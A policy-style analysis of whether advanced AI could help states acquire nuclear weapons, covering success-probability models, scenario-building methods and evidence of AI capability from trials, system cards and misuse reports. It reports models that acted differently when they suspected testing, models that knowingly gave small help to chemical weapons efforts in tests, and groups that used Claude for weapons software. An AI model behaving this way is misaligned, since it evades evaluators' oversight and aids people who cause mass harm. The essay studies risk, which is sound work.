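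| State with few designers and few plant engineers | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.18% | 1.8% |

The state with many experts would probably have managed the design anyway, so AI helps it more by saving time than by raising its chance of success. The state with few designers becomes ten times as likely to succeed. Comparing completion times would hide this increase, because without AI that state would usually never finish. But a country that lacks weapon designers often lacks plant engineers too. In the last row, AI again multiplies the chance of success by ten, but the programme still fails more than 98% of the time, so the size of the increase alone doesn't show how likely a programme is to succeed.

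The experts Bajema and Zarka surveyed expected AI to help the already skilled most. But the study's discussion of nuclear trends suggests that AI could matter more for countries newly seeking weapons than for established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. Both findings fit a newcomer with good engineers and money but little weapons experience, because it has a design problem for AI to solve and a reasonable chance of completing the remaining stages.

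The success calculation leaves out second attempts. A state whose first design fails can usually try again, so a low chance of success may only delay a patient government. The stages also affect each other. A government that saves money on designers can spend it on production, which would make AI more valuable than the table suggests. But a government that trusts a flawed AI design could waste years of production work before it finds the mistake.

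Saving time can also improve the chance of success if other countries are trying to discover the programme. A secret programme with a 10% risk of discovery each year would have about a 35% chance of staying hidden for ten years (0.9^10), and about a 42% chance for 8.2 years. AI might also lower the annual risk if the programme had to recruit fewer specialists and order fewer tests. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, who described technological conditions that undermine several old assumptions, including confidence that others can find secret weapons programmes. The experts' opinions varied, and the interviews produced no estimate of how much that confidence should fall.

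### What would change the answer

AI would matter much more if it also helped with the other stages. In the ten-year example with successive stages, cutting the eight years outside design by a quarter would save two years, as much as eliminating design work. A planner should therefore pay at least as much attention to small improvements in manufacturing as to large ones in design.

Allison and Herzog see this possibility in combining AI with 3D printing, which could let a state make parts for its own production equipment and avoid export controls. The experts surveyed by Bajema and Zarka expected incremental gains in non-nuclear components and factory efficiency, but doubted that the technology would help much with the most specialised parts. More capable robots would further weaken the argument that physical production is the bottleneck.

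AI might also make procurement easier. According to Bajema and Zarka, it can search for suppliers, manage a supply chain and help hide the purpose of an order. But the goods still have to exist, and a supplier has to ship them. An export official may also refuse the licence, even if the AI-written paperwork is excellent.

Better management might matter more than either. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argued in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that nuclear weapons programmes since about 1970 had gone more slowly and failed more often than earlier ones, although technical knowledge had become easier to get. He blamed political leaders who interfered with their scientists' work. If he is right, an AI that coordinates schedules and spots conflicts between departments could remove some delays, but leaders who overrule their scientists can also ignore the AI's advice. Bajema and Zarka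 expect human obstacles to slow the adoption of AI too, because AI specialists and nuclear engineers rarely work in the same institutions and are used to working differently.

Generous and colleagues are more open to the idea that AI will change what organisations can do. They list several long-held beliefs about research, including that complex advances require coordination among many different experts, and say that some no longer hold and others may soon prove false. They report that AI does not yet appear to let individuals or small groups seriously threaten a nation's survival, but warn that this may reflect only the current state of the technology rather than a lasting limit.

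The calculation changes most for a state that already holds enough suitable material. Suppose this raises the chance of success in the last stage of the original example from 0.2 to 0.8, but no higher, because making the parts could still fail. The programme then succeeds 36% of the time without AI (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8) and 72% of the time with a perfect design (0.9 × 1 × 0.8). AI still doubles the chance, but it now adds 36 percentage points instead of nine.

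The share of time saved grows as well. If producing the material took six of the original ten years, a state that already has it needs only four, two of them for design. Making design ten times faster then shortens the remaining programme by 45%, provided the stages still run one after another.

Iran is the obvious current example of a state that may have completed much of the material stage, because it has a stock of highly enriched uranium. It also has many experienced nuclear engineers, so an AI that replaces experts would probably help Iran less than it would help a country that had acquired material without building a nuclear industry. Such a country would be unusual, but inspectors would have particular reason to worry about it because there would be no material production to detect.

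## How is a set of scenarios built?

Whether a very capable AI would lead to more nuclear-armed states depends on who can use it, whether it helps with physical production as well as design, and how well other countries can detect a secret programme. These factors can combine in more ways than anyone could plan for, so analysts need a method for choosing a few to turn into scenarios. They commonly use a two-axis grid, morphological analysis or a ladder based on a trend.

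All of these methods work best when they start from a decision that somebody has to make. For example, a government might have to decide whether to fund a new programme to detect hidden nuclear work, when the programme would not produce results until about 2035.

### Two uncertainties on a grid

The grid belongs to a tradition called intuitive logics. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on automating scenario planning, traces this tradition to the oil company Shell. People using this approach rely on their own judgement about what causes what, usually working together in a workshop.

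The group starts by listing everything that could affect the decision, then rates each item for importance and uncertainty. Important factors whose course seems fairly clear go into every scenario as background. Factors that are important and uncertain are called critical uncertainties. The group picks two of these, describes two opposite outcomes for each, and draws the two uncertainties as crossing lines. Each of the four corners becomes a scenario, with a name and an account of how the world got there from today.

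For the detection decision, the group might choose AI ability and the state of detection.

| | Detection keeps pace | Detection lags |
|---|---|---|
| AI stays an adviser | Secret programmes remain about as hard to build and hide as they are now | Programmes are no easier to build, but inspectors miss more of them |
| AI becomes a design team | More states could try, and others would probably notice | More states could try, and others might find out too late |

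Officials can make such a grid themselves in a day or two, and most people can remember four stories. But the grid leaves out a lot. For example, the bottom row includes an AI that can do a design team's work, but the grid doesn't specify whether two companies have it or every government with enough computers does. The writer of the story has to choose, and readers may not notice the choice.

The two axes also have to be reasonably independent. If any AI that could design weapons would also greatly improve detection, the scenario in the bottom right corner would be hard to justify, and the group would have only three left.

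### Combining many factors

Morphological analysis handles more than two factors. Analysts list the factors, give each one a few possible values, and consider every combination. They then check the values in pairs and discard every combination containing two values that cannot occur together. They choose a few strongly contrasting combinations from those that remain and write a story for each.

Some analysts score the pairs instead of just accepting or rejecting them. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of future technology that might be visible from space, uses a consistency scale from 0 (none) to 3 (high). The researchers asked the AI model Claude for arguments about the pairs but chose the ratings themselves.

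Checking pairs saves a lot of work when there are many factors. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only 144 pairs of values. Each pair the analysts reject rules out a quarter of the combinations.

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers, used this method together with expert workshops in 2023, ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains that the team consulted more than 70 experts from industry, academia and government. The team began with 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five critical ones: what AI can do, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

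GO-Science described two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of the five factors, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13, and experts voted to help choose the final five scenarios. GO-Science admits that two extremes per factor are unrealistic, but it needed them to reduce the number of combinations. It then put the detail back in and scored each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every factor.

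| Factor | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Ease of access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Level of use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation between countries | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Two of the scenarios have the highest possible score for capability but very different scores for access, safety and use. In one, anyone can download unpredictable AI. In the other, a few companies control AI that is safer and already part of daily life. A government would need different policies for these two scenarios.

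No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, probably because GO-Science left out largely benign futures so that every scenario would be a hard test for policy.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the same method on a larger scale for its *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. It started with 25 factors and kept nine that were as independent of each other as possible. For example, it dropped job losses because they depend largely on how well AI can work without supervision, which other factors already covered. It checked triplets of values as well as pairs, then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten initial storylines.

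CFG excluded combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, but these reasons are not equally strong. For example, it considered an AI arms race between the United States and China unrealistic unless AI could automate AI research. This is a judgement about how governments would behave, and they might instead spend billions racing towards a breakthrough that never comes.

CFG also left out worlds in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it considered misuse more important for policy, not because it thought such worlds unlikely. The choice is defensible, but open models always lead to misuse in the finished scenarios, and someone who reads only those may take this for a research finding. Analysts should therefore publish their reasons for each exclusion along with the scenarios.

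*Polyscene* describes a related method, cross-impact balances, in which analysts estimate how each value influences the others, as well as whether they can coexist. They keep only combinations whose influences are consistent. For example, a widely available AI design team might cause detection to lag, because there would be more to look for, but it might also frighten governments into spending more on detection. Analysts would have to decide which influence was stronger, and their decision would determine which combinations they kept.

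### Extending a trend at different speeds

In a trend-based ladder, each scenario is a step along one main factor, usually the speed of progress. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published four such scenarios for AI in 2030. They are called Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*).

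The scenarios draw on a review of research, interviews with nine experts in computer science and robotics, and extensions of existing trends. Each scenario comes with an explanation of how it could happen, arguments for and against its plausibility, and a historical parallel. The parallel for the stall scenario is passenger aircraft, which got much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stopped getting faster. The parallel for the acceleration scenario is DNA sequencing, whose costs fell at an increasing rate for two decades.

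To make the steps comparable, Hobbs and colleagues scored each one on nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. They also estimated the longest tasks that AI would complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The table shows four of the nine scores and the estimate for software engineering. The last two rows are variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than the rest.

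| OECD scenario or variant | Problem solving | Checking its own reasoning | Physical manipulation | Robotic intelligence | Software tasks, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | More than a month |
| Slows, with Simple Robots | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | No separate estimate |
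| Continues, with Digital-Only AI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | No separate estimate |

The software estimates start from tasks of 137 minutes, a length that had been doubling about every seven months. In the stall, it doubles once more and then stays the same. For the other three scenarios, suppose the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

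T × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹) months.

The scenarios differ in r, the ratio of each doubling time to the one before it. If progress continues at a steady pace, r is 1 and five doublings take 35 months. If it slows so that each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, r is 1.3 and five doublings take 63 months. If it accelerates so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, r is 0.9 and five doublings take about 29 months.

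The accelerating rule cannot hold for long. When r is 0.9, the sum never exceeds 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the rule implies that AI could complete tasks of any length in less than six years. Hobbs and colleagues stop at tasks of one month, because they think task length is no longer a useful measure beyond that. They also call the 10% speedup "relatively arbitrary". With a 30% speedup per doubling, the same scenario would arrive in 2027, and with 3%, in 2034.

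The units also need care, because the one-month limit is 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which counts every hour in a calendar month. An expert working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work that many hours.

The lowest scenario on a ladder can also go out of date. In the stall scenario, AI in 2030 completes four-hour software tasks with a success rate of around 50%. But GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the research organisation METR had already measured about 12 hours at a similar success rate. The OECD published its paper that month, using information up to October 2025. AI progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario describes.

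The methods can be combined. GO-Science's 2026 edition, for instance, has a ladder of three levels of AI progress, with two scenarios on each of the lower levels.

### A worked set for nuclear proliferation

GO-Science encourages policy teams to develop its general scenarios for their own fields. The government considering a new detection programme could start with four factors, which is a manageable number.

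| Factor in 2035 | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Level of the best AI | Adviser, specialist or design team |
| Access to that AI | Controlled: only customers approved by its developers and their governments can use it. Wide: a government that suppliers refuse to serve can get it anyway |
| Physical barriers | Unchanged: producing material and parts takes about as much time and skilled work as it does now. Eased: AI reduces this substantially |
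| Detection, without the new programme | Keeps pace: a secret programme is about as likely to be found as it is now. Lags: it is less likely to be found |

The four variables give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations. An AI that is only an adviser looks incompatible with physical barriers that AI has eased, because an AI that substantially reduced the work of running a plant would be doing at least a specialist's job. This pair occurs with either kind of access and either state of detection, so removing it eliminates 2 × 2 = 4 combinations and leaves 20.

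The OECD's Simple Robots variant suggests that robots might improve a great deal while progress in other AI abilities slows. Production could then get easier even though the AI that people consult remains an adviser, so this pair may deserve a 1 instead of a 0 on the 0-to-3 scale. If robots start to improve separately, the analysts should bring back the four combinations or make robots a fifth factor.

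In the Digital-Only variant, AI does a month of professional work on a computer but is no better at physical tasks than it was in 2024. This variant is a reason to keep a scenario that combines an AI design team with unchanged physical barriers.

A stricter analyst might also remove the combination of an adviser and controlled access, because people can already download models that give technical advice and nobody can recall every copy. That would leave 18. The final set below would be the same either way, since it does not use that combination.

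The planner still has to choose among the 20 remaining combinations. A military planning paper, *Computational Scenario-based Capability Planning* (2009), used three factors with three levels each and chose three futures so that a plan suited to one would not suit another. That is a good rule, but all three futures had strong logistics, so a plan that depended on good supply lines would have passed every test. It therefore makes sense to include every value of every factor at least once, as the following five scenarios do.

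| Scenario | AI level | Access | Physical barriers | Detection | Main task for the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Adviser | Wide | Unchanged | Keeps pace | Maintain ordinary inspections and avoid overspending |
| Locked gates | Adviser | Wide | Unchanged | Lags | Get inspectors back in, or find ways to monitor from outside |
| Helpful factory | Specialist | Wide | Eased | Keeps pace | Respond to many discoveries at once |
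| Guarded design team | Design team | Controlled | Unchanged | Keeps pace | Protect the AI from theft and decide which allies may use it |
| Open design team | Design team | Wide | Eased | Lags | Improve detection and give states fewer reasons to want weapons |

Each scenario needs a short story, because a row of values does not show how events would unfold.

- *Plateau.* By 2035 anyone can get excellent technical answers from AI, but experts still have to check them and do the work. One government starts a secret weapons programme and finds that producing the material is as slow as ever. Satellite images and trade records expose the project while its main plant is still a building site.
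- *Locked gates.* AI is no more capable than in the plateau, but three governments have expelled inspectors after a regional war. Disputes over commercial secrecy keep new monitoring software out of many plants that inspectors can still visit. One of the three governments builds a weapon with ordinary engineers and very little help from AI.
- *Helpful factory.* Companies everywhere use AI that replaces scarce plant engineers and makes production easier, and weapons programmes can use it too. Four governments that once thought the work too difficult start secret programmes within five years. Intelligence services and inspectors discover all four early, and neighbouring countries demand action.
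- *Guarded design team.* Two companies have AI that could do the work of a weapon design team, and their governments allow only approved customers to use it. One state tries to steal a copy, while an ally of the two governments asks for access and hints that it may build a bomb if they refuse. Producing the material remains slow, and other countries would probably notice an attempt.
- *Open design team.* Any government with enough computers can run an AI that designs a weapon and coordinates the factories that make its parts. Secret programmes become smaller and faster, and governments start to suspect even neighbours that have nothing to hide. Two states announce that they have nuclear weapons before anyone has discovered their programmes.

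The set includes a plateau scenario because a planner can also do too much. If every scenario were alarming, an expensive detection programme would look worthwhile in all of them. GO-Science had reasons to exclude benign futures, but the government in this example needs at least one.

The plateau and locked gates scenarios differ in only one factor but call for completely different responses. In the locked gates scenario, restricting AI would achieve almost nothing, because AI contributed so little to the new weapon. The new detection programme would help only if it worked without access to the sites.

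The "helpful factory" scenario tests the argument that modest improvements in production may matter as much as large improvements in design. Better detection would add little in this scenario because existing methods already find every programme. The government would instead need agreed sanctions and enough diplomats to handle several crises at once.

In the guarded design team scenario, the danger comes from theft and from decisions about allies, which a detection programme cannot address. The most capable AI does not lead directly to new nuclear states. The open design team scenario is the extreme case. It is close to Allison and Herzog's worst case, but production is also easier. Even a successful detection programme might not be enough, so the government would also have to consider why states want weapons.

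A widely available design team, unchanged physical barriers and lagging detection form the hardest combination to leave out. States that already held suitable material would be the main concern in this scenario, because they could skip the slowest step. A planner could treat the combination as a variant of the open design team, as the OECD attaches variants to its main steps.

The set also leaves out intent, meaning whether more states want nuclear weapons. Adding intent as a factor with two values would double the total to 48 combinations, of which 40 would survive. For a decision about detection, it is simpler to assume in every story that at least one government is tempted to acquire them. A government deciding on security guarantees for its allies would need the factor, because those guarantees work mainly by changing what other states want.

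### Testing the set

*Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (2026), a paper on the future of programming, tests its scenarios for plausibility, internal consistency, usefulness for decisions, challenge to conventional thinking, and difference from current ways of working. It then uses interviews with leading practitioners to check whether the scenarios pass. These tests mostly apply to single scenarios, so a set can still be poor even if every scenario in it passes.

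A good set of scenarios covers the range of outcomes that could change the decision. For the detection programme, that means including a future in which the money would be wasted as well as futures in which the programme might prevent a disaster. The set need not include every extreme, since a world where nobody cares about nuclear weapons any more would do little to help the government decide about detection.

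The whole story has to be consistent, including the years before the final one. GO-Science required each of its narratives to cover what happened between the present and 2030. In the helpful factory, four governments start secret programmes in five years although the existing methods still work well, so the story has to explain why they expect to get away with it. They may overestimate how much AI will help them hide, or each may assume that the others will attract the attention. If no explanation is convincing, the scenario should be dropped, even though it passed the check of pairs.

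The scenarios should also lead the planner to different decisions. The planner can check this by writing down the best decision for each scenario before comparing them. If two scenarios lead to the same decision for the same reasons, one is probably unnecessary, even if their stories sound very different.

The most common mistake is to build the policy being tested into the scenarios. GO-Science avoided this by leaving out any new action by the UK government, and the proliferation set has to do the same. If "detection keeps pace" meant that the new programme had succeeded, the programme would look unnecessary in the scenarios where it had worked, and the government might cancel it. The factor therefore describes detection without the new programme. It still includes scientific progress, the work of other governments and the access that inspected states allow, because the planner does not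 control any of these.

Whether a factor is outside the planner's control depends on who is planning. One of CFG's nine factors is a binding international agreement limiting advanced AI. A small company can reasonably treat such a treaty as an outside event, but a major power deciding whether to sign has to leave its own decision out of the scenarios because it controls that decision.

### The pull of the middle and the cost of "more AI"

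When scenarios are ordered from low to high, people tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. The OECD assigned no probabilities to its scenarios, but when Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the middle two, Progress Slows and Progress Continues. The same experts considered a wide range of other outcomes plausible, which a busy official could easily forget.

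The middle is also very wide. The software tasks in the two scenarios take two and 24 full 24-hour days, or about six and 72 eight-hour working days. Judged by task length alone, the shorter tasks fit a specialist and the longer ones fit a design team, so a planner who trusts the experts' expectation still does not know which to prepare for. Both figures also assume that AI fails half the time, which would be far too often for either level.

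An even number of scenarios removes the exact midpoint, but the OECD's experience suggests that this is not enough. Descriptive names help more, as does varying several factors so that the scenarios have no single order. The helpful factory, for example, has the middle level of AI but the easiest production and the most secret programmes, so readers are unlikely to mistake it for a compromise between the plateau and the open design team.

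A ladder of scenarios is easy to explain, and analysts can compare its steps with measurements as they come in. It suits questions about how capable AI will become and how soon. But analysts who use only a ladder tend to combine several factors into one, so that scenarios with more AI also have wider access, easier production and weaker detection.

GO-Science acknowledges a similar assumption in its 2026 scenarios, which generally have people using AI more as it becomes more capable. It notes that laws, habits or limited access could prevent this. Its scenarios also show why capability alone is a poor guide to harm. Slow Burn and Open Frontier share the lowest capability score, but defences contain most of the harm in Slow Burn, while in Open Frontier almost everyone has access to powerful models and malicious use is widespread. The scenarios are invented, so they are not evidence that open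 models cause more harm, but a planner who looked only at capability would miss that possibility.

For proliferation, treating everything as "more AI" would also settle the argument about physical barriers without evidence, by assuming that production gets easier as AI gets better at design. The set would shrink to the plateau, the open design team and something in between. It would lose the guarded design team, although controlling access may be one of the few things governments can do about very capable AI. It would also lose the locked gates, a scenario in which a government that watched only AI progress would have no warning of the weapon being built.

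## Where does the evidence place AI now?

As of late November 2026, the most capable AI systems can do a specialist's work in software, and they can work for days on some well-defined projects with little supervision. In biology and chemistry, their developers rate them as useful advisers that cannot yet replace the rarest experts. Very little public evidence concerns nuclear weapons directly, so planners have to judge which scenario is closest to the present largely from evidence in other fields.

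### Advisers in a real laboratory

The most convincing way to measure uplift is a randomized trial comparing people who have AI with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use mid-2025 language models or a group that had only the internet. Both groups carried out practical tasks in a physical laboratory in dual-use biology, meaning work with both peaceful and harmful applications. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who had been in which group, so they could not pick the comparison with the most striking result.

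In the AI group, 5.2% of people (about four of 77) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (five of 76) in the other group. On a typical single task, the AI group was an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed, but the uncertainty range also included the possibility of no effect.

This result cannot rule out that AI is a useful adviser, because so few people in either group finished. Each group had about 76 people, and the completion rate without AI was 6.6%. A standard calculation shows that the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if AI raised that rate to about 22%. Suppose AI makes each task 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and a project needs three such tasks in a row. If the gains are independent, the project becomes about 2.7 times as likely to succeed (1.4³), and a trial of this size would probably miss the improvement.

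The trial shows that a model's exam results are a poor guide to how much it helps in practice. Hong and colleagues point out that leading models already outperform experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting experiments. Yet in the laboratory, novices with such a model did not do far better than novices with a search engine.

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. The companies' ratings are no substitute, because they can rest on caution as well as evidence. When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the High safeguards for biology but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. Anthropic went further in September 2026, judging in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone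 with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A system card is a developer's account of how it tested a new model, so this is the company's judgement of its own product, made without a public trial.

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes University of Cambridge research, published in July, which found that Boko Haram militants had used several chatbots for combat operations and weapons engineering, including the design of explosive devices. This shows that armed groups want AI advice, but not whether the group's weapons worked any better, which would take a comparison with what its members could have done from manuals and experience. For biological weapons, which are far more dangerous, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that no AI-enabled attack had yet happened, which is one reason informed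 people still disagree about the risk.

### Replacing a rare expert

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about whether AI can replace a scarce weapons specialist. It releases its most capable model in two versions. Claude Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos has fewer and goes mainly to organisations it has vetted. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for replacing a world-leading specialist in the development of new weapons.

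Anthropic reached the same verdict on its next models, though it held the judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reported that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the system card's account of an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult research problems. Sixteen people took part in each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth elements. Thirteen in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Opus 5.5.

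If the graders are right, the model cut three weeks of work to about two days. But both figures are people's estimates, and neither comes from a team that did the same task without AI. The reports were also weak on feasibility, with none scoring higher than 3 out of 10. Anthropic found that the model was very good at literature review and computational analysis but showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research with little bearing on the problem and overrating minor variations on existing work.

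Experts can reject such ideas, but a team without expertise may not recognise them. In this exercise, Mythos 5.2 works as long and as fast as a specialist but makes too many serious errors to count as one on the three-level scale.

OpenAI's newest results support the same conclusion. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, cites a test in which two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without its usual safeguards. They found it weak at combining known biological concepts into new threats. However, they used short, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialised knowledge. Skilled users who asked precise questions might have got more help from it.

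In another test of GPT-6.2 Astra, the research company Sequitur measured how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could complete without further instructions once a run had started. The model had to modify harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data. Work of this kind would take several weeks in a real laboratory. Because the project was simulated and assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, the test left out most of what makes laboratory work hard for a newcomer. OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be worrying.

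That is a general problem with these assessments. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear which result would have changed its mind. He doubts that the present method would catch the decisive improvement in advance. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that the 5.2 models expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

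AI also does not need to meet CB-2 to help a government copy an old weapon. Such a government is more likely to be short of competent engineers, and AI below CB-2 can replace some of them.

### What weapons developers have done with AI

The clearest public example of such replacement comes from Yemen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a group in the north of the country that was developing guided rockets and missiles. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and another reviewing the code.

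Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours members were asking Claude to help find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. It banned the group's accounts, but by then the group had built simulation software that runs without Claude.

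Claude met most of the conditions for a specialist on the three-level scale. It did the work of trained programmers, and people took the finished software to a test site. It was not a design team, because the members of the group divided up the work and handled the hardware themselves. Claude replaced labour that the group would otherwise have had to find, but the evidence is limited because the test failed and nobody outside the group knows whether the software or another part of the rocket was at fault.

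Anthropic describes five other cases involving conventional weapons. In one, a small team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a swarm of attack drones, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. In another, a user in China produced a technical proposal of more than 200 pages for a naval defence system and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer. In the development cases, the people involved already had the hardware and knew how to use it. This fits Bajema and Zarka's view that AI mostly speeds up the work of people who already have expertise.

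These cases are not a representative sample of what weapons developers do, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel ones, can only see its own service, and may have missed people who were better at hiding. The cases also lag behind the technology, since only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos. To measure its models' abilities more directly, Anthropic has built new tests of intelligence targeting and conventional weapons engineering, and it reports that its models have steadily improved on these simulated tasks.

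According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic stopped several scientists whose research could have supported biological weapons, and in one case it found signs that the work was for a military research body. These cases show that skilled scientists find the models worth using. They are weak evidence of how many people are trying to build weapons, because Anthropic often could not tell whether the purpose was a weapon or a vaccine. Anthropic had considered Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 too weak to give such scientists meaningful help with dangerous research, but it has since tightened its rules because newer models can handle much more complex work.

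Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported in February that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts in some of Anthropic's own tests. This result concerns the models' willingness to help, which is separate from their ability. Planners need to know both, because a willing model may be of little use, and safeguards can restrict a very useful one.

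### Doing the work of a team

The evidence on automated design teams begins with how long a task AI can complete unaided. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated that the length of task an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time is 16 hours or more. METR warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer, so the lack of a higher figure since then does not mean that progress has stopped. A specialist could also take on a task of 16 hours, or two working days, but would complete it more reliably. METR's tasks also have clearer goals than most engineering projects.

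Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* adds that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 AI agents (copies of a model that each carry out part of a job) for eight days to build a prototype operating system.

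A design team differs from a collection of specialists in that it reconciles their work, so the operating system is the strongest public sign that AI can do this. But companies choose which successes to announce, and a prototype may not be reliable. Coordination is also unusually easy in software, because agents can run the whole system at any moment to see whether the parts fit. The electronic devices are closer to ordinary engineering, but they were small consumer products, and an outside company, Diode, supported their manufacture.

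AI does worse when nobody has defined success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering by themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way. Two cases are very few, and newer models have appeared since, but Mythos 5.2 also did the technical work well and judged its value badly in the expert exercise.

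In the best-documented attempt to see how far AI has replaced a research team, METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and people remained in control of the work.

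METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times its earlier level (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). This is a large effect for a single year, but it applies to a well-funded company full of experts and does not show what the same AI would do for an organisation without them.

The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish,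 an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that publishing the details would help others go faster.

Employees' impressions are much less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them with little thought and partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a small staff survey to argue that automated research posed little risk. It also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before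 fully automating any of it.

Mowshowitz quotes METR's conclusion that an early version of Mythos 5.2 is unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research. METR also reported that the model solved a clear majority of Anthropic's internal research tasks that each represent about a month of unpublished academic work. Tasks of this length are at the upper end of a specialist's range, but these had answers that Anthropic could score.

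Anthropic's public position on its threshold for automated research changed within weeks. In September it reported that Opus 5.5 was "far from substituting" for its research staff and that it saw no lasting doubling of progress due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the day after it released Mythos 5.2 it stated in a stock market filing that it had reached the threshold. It based this on the progress it expects from future models, since the threshold covers acceleration that the company either observes or expects. Reaching the threshold therefore does not mean that an AI team can now replace a human one.

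### What is known about nuclear weapons

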